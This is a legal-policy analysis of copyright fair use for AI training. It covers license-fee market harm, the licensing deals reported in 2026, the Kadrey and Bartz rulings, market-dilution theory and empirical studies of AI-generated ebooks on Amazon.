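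Arguing about whether Anthropic needed the lyrics is therefore risky for both sides. By calling the lyrics dispensable, Anthropic weakens its reason for copying them, but it also makes the copying harder to blame for any new songs Claude writes. The publishers can't easily argue both that Anthropic had no use for the lyrics and that training on them lets Claude write rival songs. They don't have this problem when Claude reproduces exact lyrics, because a model must have been trained on a song's words to recite them from memory, however little those words help it with coding. On exact lyrics, Anthropic relies on other evidence, including an expert analysis that it says shows Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics.

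## Does an unpaid license fee count as market harm?

If novels or lyrics make a language model better, their owners could in principle charge developers for permission to train on them. A developer that trains without paying has then arguably already caused a loss, whatever its model later writes. Copyright owners like this theory because they don't have to prove anything about readers, but it is fiercely disputed. Outsiders filed 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation, and *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that more of them discussed the licensing market than any other issue.

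### The circle

Suppose a developer trains on Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night* without paying, and that permission would have cost $5,000. Her argument then runs like this:

1. The copying cost Bartz a $5,000 fee.
2. The developer owed her the fee only if it needed her permission.
3. It needed her permission only if the training was not fair use.
4. To decide whether the training was fair use, the court has to consider what the copying cost her.

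A court that counts the unpaid $5,000 as market harm under the fourth factor has already assumed that the training was unfair. The same reasoning would defeat almost any fair use defense, because people who rely on fair use generally haven't paid. If Bartz's publisher started selling permission to quote her novel at $50 a sentence, a critic who quoted two sentences in a hostile review without paying would cause $100 in market harm. Quotation in reviews is one of the oldest fair uses, and a publisher shouldn't be able to end it by offering to sell licenses.

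### How Texaco breaks the circle

Judge Newman's opinion in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* avoids this circle by relying on evidence from outside the lawsuit. Other companies were already buying permission to photocopy from the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit clearinghouse, so the court could identify the publishers' loss without first deciding that Texaco owed them money. The court therefore counted only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

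Music companies want courts to treat AI training the same way. The record labels' trade group, RIAA, and its allies filed the *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) in the lyrics case against Anthropic. They argue that circularity is a danger only if the market is hypothetical, and that the decisions developers cite involved no real market. One of those decisions concerned snippets of songs in new arrangements for student choirs.

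That description doesn't fit all the decisions. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed seven concert posters at reduced size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The owner of the posters licensed its images and was willing to license these. The Second Circuit still refused to count the lost fee as market harm, because using the posters as historical illustrations was transformative. Twelve years later the same court did count lost fees against TVEyes, even though it thought the service somewhat transformative. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes.

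The two decisions are consistent if market harm depends on what the customer received. TVEyes's subscribers watched Fox News's own footage, while a thumbnail in a book was a poor substitute for a concert poster. A lost fee would then count when the use gives people something the owner sells. That reading fits a chatbot that fetches news articles and reproduces them in its answers better than it fits training, because nobody receives the training copies.

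An owner who can prove substitution hardly needs to claim a lost license fee as well. Meta's lawyers imagined an artist who copies books to make confetti and harms no author's market by failing to pay. The RIAA correctly answers that confetti doesn't compete with books, but that answer relies on competition, not on the missing fee.

*Texaco* has a further weakness when the law is uncertain. A cautious company may pay for permission it doesn't need because a lawsuit would cost more, and its payment becomes evidence that the next company should pay too. But free copying can also stop a market from forming, as when Meta dropped its license talks and used a shadow library instead. If a court took the absence of deals as proof that no market was likely to develop, Meta would benefit from its own copying.

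### Why the two judges refused, and the Copyright Office did not

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the authors and Meta disagreed over whether anyone would license ordinary trade books for training. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the question irrelevant because the authors were not "legally entitled to monopolize" that market even if it existed. He reasoned that unpaid license fees for a transformative use never count as market harm, and he had already found the training transformative.

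Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached the same result through slightly different reasoning. Anthropic had told him that negotiating licenses would cost more than the licenses were worth. The evidence could have supported either side, so he assumed in the authors' favor that a market could develop, but he held that the Copyright Act did not entitle them to exploit it. In his view, *Texaco* and *TVEyes* concerned losses of something the Act already protected, and the Act does not protect fees for a fair use.

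For both judges, then, whether the lost fee counts as market harm depends on the first factor. If the use is highly transformative, evidence about licensing will not help the owner.

Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* argues that Alsup ignored a market that already existed. Proof of that market would probably not have changed his ruling, because he assumed one could develop and still refused to protect it. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that training copies violate the owner's reproduction right whatever the model outputs, and that this violation itself harms the market. But the copies violate that right only if they are not fair use, so the argument is circular.

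Publishers' trade groups make a better criticism in the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in a case about the Mosaic language models. They say neither judge asked what widespread copying of this kind would do to the licensing market, though the fourth factor requires that question. They have a point, because if every developer trains for free, nobody will sell a training license. A rule that treats this outcome as irrelevant needs more defense than the page or so each judge gave it.

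But Chhabria did not think that training should generally be free. He wrote that a developer that loses on fair use will often have to buy a license rather than stop training. In his view, the developer has to pay because it lost on grounds other than the unpaid fee, such as market dilution.

The U.S. Copyright Office would count lost license fees as market harm only where licensing is a realistic option. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the Office's view that the public benefit of AI does not support unlicensed use where licensing options "exist or are likely to be feasible". Without such options, there is no working market to harm. The RIAA omits this condition when it quotes the Office as having recognized that "licensing markets are available to meet AI training needs", because it leaves out the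 word "where" that precedes this phrase in the Office's text. The Copyright Alliance goes further than the Office in its October 2026 brief against OpenAI, contending that "robust" markets for AI training already exist.

### What developers were paying for in 2026

Whether a market for training licenses exists depends on what developers have bought. News reports tend to call every payment to a publisher an AI licensing deal, but only some of the money buys permission to train.

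Among the clearest examples is Amazon's May 2025 agreement with *The New York Times*, which, according to the RIAA, lets Amazon train its AI on the newspaper's editorial content. Microsoft made a training deal with the book publisher HarperCollins in November 2024. The public terms were $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher, and authors could decline. In music, all three major record companies have licensed recordings to KLAY, a startup that trains only on licensed music. The major music publishers have also made AI deals over lyrics with Musixmatch, a lyrics data company. Those deals are the closest parallel to the lyrics in Claude's training data, although Musixmatch does not develop a general-purpose model.

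Other deals mainly pay for retrieval. The Associated Press supplies current news for Google's Gemini chatbot, and the search company ProRata had signed more than 500 publications by June 2025. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions, has agreements with the publishers of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These deals show that there are markets for displaying current or specialized text, which supports the case of an owner whose articles a chatbot fetches without permission, but they are little evidence of the price of training. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes the same distinction in its brief in the OpenAI case. The foundation considers the training probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

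Most license prices are secret. The largest price in the publishers' brief is US$150 million, for News Corp's deal with Meta, reported in March 2026. Three months earlier, Meta had announced that it was adding more real-time news to its chatbot, so much of the money may be for retrieval rather than training.

Developers also pay for access to text they could not otherwise get, or could not get reliably. Reddit has sold access to its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Sag points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts and could not sue for infringement, so the companies can't have been paying it to give up such a claim. They got a dependable data feed and avoided a dispute over the site's terms of service. Similarly, a developer that pays to see a publisher's unpublished archive is buying a copy, much as a library does, and may not need a separate license to train.

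Payment for crawling is a newer form of the same thing. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system that lets a site charge AI crawlers for each page request and block those that don't pay. The charge is for access to the page, regardless of what the crawler then does with it. Sites need a technical barrier because the older method, a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may visit, can't block crawlers that ignore it. Kang notes that the judge in the OpenAI litigation called its directives "merely requests".

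Some payments to copyright holders settle lawsuits. Universal and Warner sued the AI music generator Udio in 2024, and the licenses they announced with it in late 2025 also settled those suits. The *Bartz* settlement provided about $3,000 per work and included no license. Sag argues in his brief for the OpenAI litigation that licenses "granting access or avoiding litigation" don't establish a broader market.

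He is right about access, but his point about litigation is weaker. Any copyright license is partly a promise not to sue, and the companies that paid for photocopying before *Texaco* were presumably worried about lawsuits too. A court can give little weight to a deal that settles an existing suit, but if it disregarded every buyer who feared one, it could hardly find a licensing market. KLAY's licenses are useful evidence because the company bought them before training and was not settling a lawsuit.

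The publishers' and record companies' briefs also cite estimates of the market's size, but these deserve little weight. The Association of American Publishers values the market for AI training licenses at $7.47 billion, rising to $52.4 billion in a decade. The study behind that figure covers all AI training datasets, including images, video and audio for buyers such as carmakers and hospitals, and much of that may be unrelated to permission to copy published writing. The RIAA's figure, from a different research firm, was $3.59 billion for 2025, less than half as much.

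By 2026 there was a market for training licenses, at least for large news publishers, book publishers with willing authors, and music companies. It was small compared with the amount of text developers use.

### Can anyone license the internet?

Sag's main argument against counting these fees is that the market could never supply what developers need. In his November 2025 essay, he calculates that *The New York Times* would take about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. Even then, the text would be too uniform for a general-purpose model. Few owners are as large as the *Times*, and nobody will negotiate separately over millions of blog posts that each add almost nothing.

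Sag also doubts that a collecting society could solve the problem. ASCAP, which licenses public performances of songs in the United States, knows roughly which songs people play. A society for AI training would have no comparable way to divide its money, because nobody can reliably trace an answer from Claude to particular documents. Suppose it collected $1 billion a year for Llama 3's training data and divided the money in proportion to each work's length. A 100,000-word novel would earn about $8 a year, and a 500-word blog post would earn about four cents, which is below ASCAP's $1 minimum for a direct deposit.

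Rightsholders reply that they are not asking developers to license everything on the open internet. The Authors Guild (2025) made this point to the White House science office, and said it wants developers to pay for professionally written books and journalism. It said that such licenses are readily available but that the big companies have mostly turned them down recently. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton also limits the argument to professionally created works, and contends that the number of licenses is manageable and that developers can afford them.

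At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, licensing all 196,640 books in Books3 would cost just under $1 billion, less than Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. At the same price per word, licensing Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would cost about $600 billion. Developers would not pay book rates for web pages, but the comparison suggests that the Authors Guild is right that they could afford to license books, and that Sag is right that they could not afford to license the internet.

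Sag could answer that the law gives a blogger the same rights as a novelist. The Authors Guild can decide not to ask for payment for blog posts, but it can't waive the bloggers' claims. If training requires a license, it seems to require one for everything. Under *Texaco*, however, whether lost fees count depends on the market for each kind of work. A court could count the fee for a novel, which some developers have paid, but not a fee for a blog post, since nobody has ever sold such a license. This result is not especially fair to bloggers, since it favors owners organized enough to have a market, but it follows from a test based on actual or likely markets.

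Developers who want to license books face other obstacles besides money. Authors usually hold the training rights, and Meta presented evidence in *Kadrey* that no organization could license them collectively. Where publishers did hold training rights, those rights were only regional. The Copyright Clearance Center has since begun to offer collective licenses for AI systems. Sag doubts that the owners have given it the necessary authority. If he is right, a developer could buy its license and still be sued by an author who never joined. Publishers have also started to offer whole catalogs through data platforms such as Cashmere, which Princeton University Press joined in August 2026.

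A single institution can be on both sides of this market. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes MIT researchers who want to train AI systems on scholarly work and MIT publishing units that hope to sell such work to outsiders.

### Owners who are small or cannot be found

Techstrong, which publishes news for software professionals, reports in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) that no AI company has ever paid it for training, and that it cannot find out which companies used its articles. A developer that never asked for a license has not shown that it couldn't get one, though developers might cite Techstrong's experience as proof that no market reaches small publishers. Techstrong has a website and a business address, so finding it would have taken minutes.

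An owner in this position should have to identify a realistic way to sell permission. The owner could point to its own offer or to a collective license from an organization authorized to grant one, along with evidence that developers have paid for comparable work. A general statement that AI companies spend billions on data would not be enough.

The developer has the burden of proving fair use, so it should have to show why it could not get permission to use the plaintiffs' works at a reasonable cost. Evidence that nobody could license the whole internet is weak on this point, because owners who sue can be found. The developer may also have to explain why it could not leave out the works it could not license, as the RIAA says Anthropic should. Leaving out one novel is easy, but leaving out every page without a known owner might remove most of the web.

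Class actions complicate this question because a class includes owners who have not come forward. In the *Bartz* settlement, owners claimed more than nine-tenths of the listed works, which suggests that most owners of book copyrights will claim a payment if it is large enough. The rate would be much lower for text in general, because the list contained only books with registered copyrights, and few people register blog posts or would fill in a form to claim a payment of four cents.

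If no one can find the owner of a work, no one could have bought a license for it, so the unpaid fee is not a real loss. Legislation could change that. Under extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries have long used for some kinds of copying, a society that represents many owners in a field may also license the works of non-members unless they opt out. According to the summary in AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), the Copyright Office prefers to let voluntary markets develop but suggests extended collective licensing for sectors where they prove unworkable. The U.S. Department of Justice, although it supports OpenAI on fair use, told the court that the President has encouraged Congress to consider enabling licensing frameworks.

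Such a law would weaken the developers' claim that permission is impossible to get. It would not settle how a collecting society should divide the money, and Congress would also have to decide who keeps the share of an owner who never claims it.

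## Does copyright protect authors against a flood of competing works?

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count unpaid license fees as market harm. Chhabria thought authors had a much better argument in market dilution, meaning sales lost to AI-written works that copy none of an author's protected text. He expected this argument to succeed in many cases. Alsup had rejected the same argument two days earlier in a few sentences. No appeals court has settled the disagreement.

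### From a copied book to a lost sale

Applied to Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night*, the argument runs in five steps, and each step attracts a different objection.

| Step in the argument | Main objection |
|---|---|
| A developer copies *The Lost Night* along with many other books. | Developers seldom deny this. |
| Training on the books makes the model better at writing thrillers. | The model might write them about as well without her novel, or without any novels still in copyright. |
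| People use the model to produce thrillers that contain none of her protected text. | She has no rights over such books. |
| Readers buy those thrillers instead of hers, or never find hers among them. | Readers who want a particular author won't accept a substitute, and developers' economists have found no fall in sales. |
| Her loss is therefore an effect of the copying. | The flood would have come without her book, and it hurts all thriller writers alike. |

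Opponents often sum up their case with the claim that competition is not infringement, which is the subtitle of the first part of the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026). The claim is true, but it doesn't rebut the argument. Bartz alleges that the developer infringed her copyright by copying her novel. She would not be claiming that an AI-written thriller infringes it too. The rival thrillers matter only because courts applying the fourth factor consider the effect of that copying on her market. The dispute is over whether "effect" includes sales lost to books that anyone is free to write.

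### Why Chhabria would count the loss

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that copyright exists to give people an incentive to write, and that a lost sale weakens this incentive whether or not the competing book copied anything. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that the only harm that matters is market substitution, and Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution". A cruel parody can ruin a song's sales without replacing the song, but someone who buys a machine-written romance buys it instead of another one.

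Meta objected that dilution had never made a difference in a fair use case. Chhabria replied that earlier cases usually involved a single new work, and one similar novel takes few sales from another. Google's book search could at most show people parts of the books it had scanned. A language model can produce millions of new works with very little time or creativity from the person using it. He thought courts should not ignore an obvious harm just because no earlier technology could cause it.

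The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a month before. *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy* quotes the Office's warning that the speed and scale of AI writing would bring authors more competition for sales and "more difficulty for audiences in finding them". The second harm can occur even if no reader prefers the AI-written books.

Chhabria expected some works to suffer more than others. He wrote that Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some of theirs. He thought news articles were especially vulnerable, because their readers mainly want a clear and accurate account, and that gardening books were in a similar position. Typical romance and spy novels could lose a substantial part of their market, though *The Catcher in the Rye* might not. He was unsure about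 memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He thought AI-generated books would do little harm to Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

He only partly addressed a difficulty with this ranking. The works he considered most exposed are often the most factual, and copyright protects only the way they express their facts. If a gardener asks a chatbot how to prune roses instead of buying a book, the chatbot mostly replaces advice that copyright doesn't protect. Under the Google Books decision, sales lost because a snippet supplies a fact don't count as market harm. A gardening author would therefore have to show how much of the loss came from the chatbot replacing the book's writing rather than its advice, which a romance novelist would seldom need to do.

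### Why the authors in Kadrey lost anyway

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* mentioned dilution neither in their complaint nor in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed press reports of AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria said the discussion left four questions open:

- Could Llama, as opposed to some other model, write such books, or would it soon be able to?
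- Did the books compete with these plaintiffs' works, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence?
- How many sales had they taken, and would they take more as models improved?
- How much greater was the threat because Meta could copy the plaintiffs' books?

Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and it had not shown that its copying would be harmless in the future. But its expert had found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after Llama 3 came out, and the plaintiffs offered no data in reply. They asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in the Internet Archive case, but he refused. The Internet Archive gave people complete copies of books, so the Second Circuit only had to infer that some readers would take a free copy instead of paying. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria would have had to infer that people would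 use Llama to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of the plaintiffs', and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

He added that any evidence of dilution that a jury could have used would have sent the case to trial. Reaching a jury would therefore take little evidence, though persuading one would take more. Mass Law Blog interprets the opinion as requiring proof that the defendant's own model will produce full-length works in the plaintiff's genre and that these reach the market at scale. The parties would also have to agree on the relevant market or litigate its definition. An AI-written spy novel competes with *The Lost Night* if the market is thrillers, but hardly at all if it is psychological suspense about female friendship.

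Because Meta won, Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to the result, and other judges may treat it as a side remark. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, complains that he appeared to raise the theory on his own and with little precedent. The complaint is only partly right, because although the authors barely argued the point, Meta and a group of law professors argued against it, and Chhabria answered them.

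### Teaching children to write

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, so his answer did not depend on sales figures. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competing works. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to advance original works, not to protect authors from competition.

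Chhabria called the comparison inapt because one person with a language model can produce countless books. The Copyright Alliance called it "absurd" for much the same reason. The Copyright Office had already rejected the broader comparison between training and human learning. It wrote that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and produces a model that creates "at superhuman speed and scale". The Office quoted the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that the rights in the Copyright Act were designed around human limits that training removes. On this account, the law could leave people free to learn from a novel because none of them could write more than a few books that competed with it.

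Schoolchildren also differ from model developers in that a child who reads a library book makes no copy, so she needs no defense and no court reaches the fourth factor. A school that photocopied ten thousand novels for its writing class would need a defense, but few judges would count the novels its pupils later wrote as harm to the novels they had studied. Alsup's comparison is useful as a reminder that courts have not treated competition from a book's readers as an injury to the book. It doesn't show whether courts left such competition out on principle or because it was always small.

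### Excluded on principle, or just too small to notice?

In its September motion for summary judgment against the authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that a type of harm that doesn't count does not start to count "simply because there is the potential for more of it". Under *Campbell*, a songwriter has no remedy even if a parody destroys the whole market for her song. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to new books, arguing that an author has no more right to complain about a non-infringing AI novel than about one by a human who had read her work.

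Some of OpenAI's precedents are weaker than they look. In one, a company called Bleem sold software for playing PlayStation games on a computer and put screenshots of the games in its advertisements. In another, a newspaper publisher advertised its television listings by showing a cover of *TV Guide*. The copied material appeared only in the advertising, so the courts described the competition as coming from a work that did not "in any way make use of" the plaintiff's material. Authors say that a language model does make use of their material.

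*Sega* and *Connectix* are better cases for developers. A games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console, and Connectix copied Sony's code to build a substitute for the PlayStation. In both cases the copying did make the competition possible, and the Ninth Circuit still considered that competition legitimate. Chhabria said these cases were different because the companies wanted only functional information about how the consoles worked, which copyright doesn't protect. A language model improves because it trains on the authors' expression.

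The disagreement then depends on what a rival thriller takes from *The Lost Night*. Any novelist may learn from Bartz how to pace a chapter or hide a clue, and if that is all a model takes from her, the rival book uses nothing she owns. OpenAI quotes William Patry, who writes in his copyright treatise that sales lost to a copied style should not count because the harm "must be caused by the use of expression". Patry has also called the dilution theory "nuts", but his test helps OpenAI less than that opinion does, because training uses the expression in a whole novel even if none of it reappears in the output. If that use is what makes the model's thrillers good enough to sell, the resulting loss might meet his test.

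The *Ross* decision is also hard to reconcile with a rule that only outputs containing protected expression can do harm. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, whose product took customers from Westlaw without showing them any headnotes. But Ross built a single product that served the same purpose as Westlaw, so the decision gives limited support to a novelist suing over a general-purpose chatbot.

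OpenAI's absolute rule is hard to defend on the statute's wording, which refers to the effect of the use and doesn't limit it to competition from copies. Under Chhabria's approach, though, the same AI-assisted thrillers could count as both a harm to Bartz and a benefit to the public. Courts also weigh public benefits under the fourth factor, especially the creation of new expression, and Chhabria gave Meta some credit because Llama would help people write. A judge would have to decide whether thousands of extra thrillers, written largely by machine, are the kind of new expression Congress wanted to encourage.

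### The October 2026 briefs

In the OpenAI litigation, at least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discussed market dilution, according to Kang, whose organization, Authors Alliance, opposes the theory. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to AI-generated books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that the better the company's models became, the more genre fiction authors would worry "about us substituting for them on Amazon". The prediction suggests that the employee foresaw competition in one of the markets Chhabria considered vulnerable. It isn't evidence that readers have switched to AI-generated books, or that they would switch because the models were trained on copied novels.

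The authors make that causal claim in their brief, which the Authors Guild quotes as saying that OpenAI's models can displace writers "precisely because it exploited their works". To prove it, the authors would need to compare the models with ones trained on other text.

On the other side, Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition" and warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Suppose a novelist photocopies fifty romances to study how they work and then writes her own. If dilution counts, the sales of her novel weigh against her claim that the photocopying was fair. Chhabria would answer that one novel can't have a substantial effect. That answer protects her, but it may not protect a popular research tool. Historians use Google's book search to write new histories, some of which compete with the books Google scanned. Chhabria treated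 such tools as giving access only to the originals and did not discuss what their users write.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, pointed out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market. Defeating a developer's fair use defense would not give her that right, only a claim against the developer for copying her books. The argument is stronger as a warning about leverage, because an author whose permission a developer needs could refuse it to hold back competitors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) had already opposed the theory in April, in the lyrics case against Anthropic. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Trump administration's filing in the OpenAI case also rejects harm that doesn't involve substitution for protected expression. The theory is also in dispute in the Mosaic case, where the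 *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026), from CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice, supports the developers.

Sag, who supports neither party, takes a middle position. He argues that individual rights are "a poor fit" for the speculative, collective harms that people call market dilution. But he accepts that something narrower, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution", may count as market harm "in appropriate circumstances". This concession is notable because Chhabria cited Sag's 2024 article as arguing that harm of this sort does not count unless the outputs themselves infringe. Chhabria also borrowed the term "indirect substitution" from that article.

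### When the model imitates one author

When assessing market harm, a court can count more than copied text without counting every competing book. Some non-infringing outputs are tied much more closely to one writer than others are, and an experiment shows how close the tie can be.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading writing programs and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and some examples, readers with the same literary training as the graduates strongly preferred the human writing. A larger group of college-educated general readers preferred the AI passages for prose quality and showed no clear preference on style.

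The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 authors. After this, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% for quality. General readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. The median cost of fine-tuning on an author and generating a novel's length of raw text was $81, though someone would still have to turn that text into a coherent book.

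A company that did this with Bartz's novels and sold the results as new psychological thrillers could not easily blame the general state of the market for her lost sales. It would have needed copies of her novels to fine-tune on them, and the readers most likely to buy the imitations are her own. She could describe that harm without relying on anyone else's losses. She would still face OpenAI's serious objection that anyone may use a style, but causation would be much easier to prove.

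The experiment is less informative about general training because it did not compare models trained with and without copyrighted books, so the contribution of the original training is unknown. The readers judged short passages and did not buy anything. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may not need fine-tuning to please trained readers. For genre novelists, the more worrying result is that general readers preferred the unmodified models, which suggests that acceptable prose could flood the market without anyone imitating a particular novelist.

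### What would have happened without this book?

For a general-purpose model, causation is the hardest part of the theory. In the earlier invented example, *The Lost Night* sells 10,000 copies a year. It would have sold 12,000 if nobody had built language models, and 10,010 if the developer had left out only that novel. A third case can be added, in which the developer uses no copyrighted books, the model writes duller thrillers, and Bartz's novel sells 11,200 copies. Her loss is 2,000, 10 or 1,200 copies, depending on which case is compared with actual sales.

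Chhabria's comparison, with models not trained on copyrighted books, gives 1,200. This comparison is sensible because the technology itself is not the infringement and Meta copied far more than one plaintiff's books. But the size of the loss then depends on how well a model would write without training on copyrighted books, and existing tests of models trained on openly licensed data did not measure fiction writing.

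Chhabria also expected developers who lose on fair use to buy licenses rather than give up books. If Meta had licensed the novels, Llama would write the same thrillers and Bartz would lose the same sales. The only difference would be the license fee, and Chhabria said losing that fee doesn't count as market harm. Developers could therefore argue that the dilution theory is just a claim for lost license fees. But courts don't excuse a pirate because a licensed edition would have taken the same sales. They compare unlicensed copying with no copying, and under that comparison the lost sales still count.

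### A harm shared by everybody

Even with the right comparison, the authors who lose the most may not be the ones who can sue. A flood of AI thrillers hurts everyone who writes thrillers, including those whose books no developer copied. Someone who publishes her first thriller after a model has finished training faces the same competition as Bartz but has no infringement claim over that training. The next Agatha Christie, the most sympathetic victim Chhabria describes, may be in this position. Famous novelists whose books the developers copied can sue, although they may lose few readers. OpenAI quotes Chhabria's doubts about harm to well-known authors in its defense against the bestselling writers who are suing it.

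The statute adds to the difficulty because it refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular. If the developer can show that leaving out *The Lost Night* would have changed almost nothing, it can make the same argument against every other author in its collection. Every author would then lose, even though the model's abilities may depend on their books taken together.

That result would reward a developer for copying more. A company that trained on 200,000 books could deny that any one of them mattered, while a company that trained on five thrillers might have trouble doing so. The fourth factor partly addresses this problem because it also covers the harm that would result if the conduct became widespread. Alsup relied on that part of the factor when he refused to disregard the loss from a single pirated book.

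Alsup also let Anthropic justify its use of any one book by its need for a huge number of them. If a developer can defend copying one novel by citing the usefulness of all the books together, the novelist should be able to cite the harm from copying all of them, rather than only the harm from copying that novel.

This reply refutes the argument that each book was too small to matter, but not OpenAI's argument that the harm is of the wrong kind. If a thief takes a cent from each of a million bank accounts, a court can add up the cents because each one belonged to somebody. Authors don't own their future sales in the same way, so they can add their losses together only if the law recognizes those losses. Each plaintiff would also need evidence that her own book is among those losing readers.

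Winning an infringement suit would also not stop models from producing competing works. If developers responded by licensing books, an author who refused could keep her thriller out of the training data, but she would still compete with thrillers from models trained on other authors' books.

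## Have AI-made works reduced the earnings of human creators?

Judge Chhabria rejected the dilution claim in *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs had no sales data to support it. Researchers have since gathered such data for ebooks on Amazon. Self-published novels with no sign of AI text earned about 17% less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. Nobody has established how much of that drop AI caused, let alone how much came from training on copyrighted books.

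### Three times as many new books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counts new English-language ebooks on Amazon. The monthly number rose from about 100,000 between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Growth was fastest in nonfiction. For travel books, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

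To find out how many of these books involved AI, the economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram detected almost no AI text in books from before 2023. It detected some in 23% of the books released in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

Most of these AI books have very few readers. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a measure of readership. The AI books averaged about 6 ratings, while the others averaged more than 80. Part of the gap is because AI books are newer and cluster in different categories. After adjusting for both, the economists found that AI books had about 61% fewer ratings.

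Much of the remaining gap reflects differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. More than 40% of the books by authors who started publishing after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. When the same author published books with and without AI, the AI books still did worse, but the gap was 35% to 40% as large.

### Fourteen thousand novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a random sample of 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers, fantasy novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It leaves out titles that never reached a modest sales rank, because a book that nobody buys takes no sales from anyone, although it may clutter search results. One of the five largest US publishers provided daily sales, prices and ranks up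 to June 2026.

The researchers got the full text of every novel by asking authors for it, borrowing ebooks from libraries or buying them. Pangram then labeled each novel passage by passage. The table divides the novels by the share of passages that Pangram flagged and covers sales up to 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
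|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("AI-heavy") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

An AI-heavy novel may still be partly written by a person. The researchers counted every passage that Pangram did not label as human-written, so a novelist who had a chatbot rework a third of her book could fall into this group. But nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI-generated, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*.

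AI-heavy novels rose from 0.2% of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026. The most successful one sold about 80,000 copies in its first year and earned about $643,000. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text when they upload a book but doesn't tell buyers, so customers had no easy way to distinguish these novels from the rest.

Most authors did not publish faster after they began using AI. The researchers followed 824 author names after each had published a first AI-heavy novel, and only 311 published more per month afterwards than before. Among the 385 that released further AI-heavy novels, 287 sped up. One person can write under many names, so the busiest producers probably publish more than these figures show. The researchers cite a romance writer who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies.

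### Why the most quoted figure proves little

The best-known result from this study compares the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The number of titles that sold at least one copy in the quarter rose 19.2-fold, while revenue rose only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell to about 46% of its starting level. The average title earned less because it sold far fewer copies. Revenue per copy rose by about 22%, although Rogelberg describes the result as a fall in revenue per book sold.

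Much of the fall of more than half could come from the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter, every book in it was new. Three years later, most were months or years old, and novels usually sell best when they first come out.

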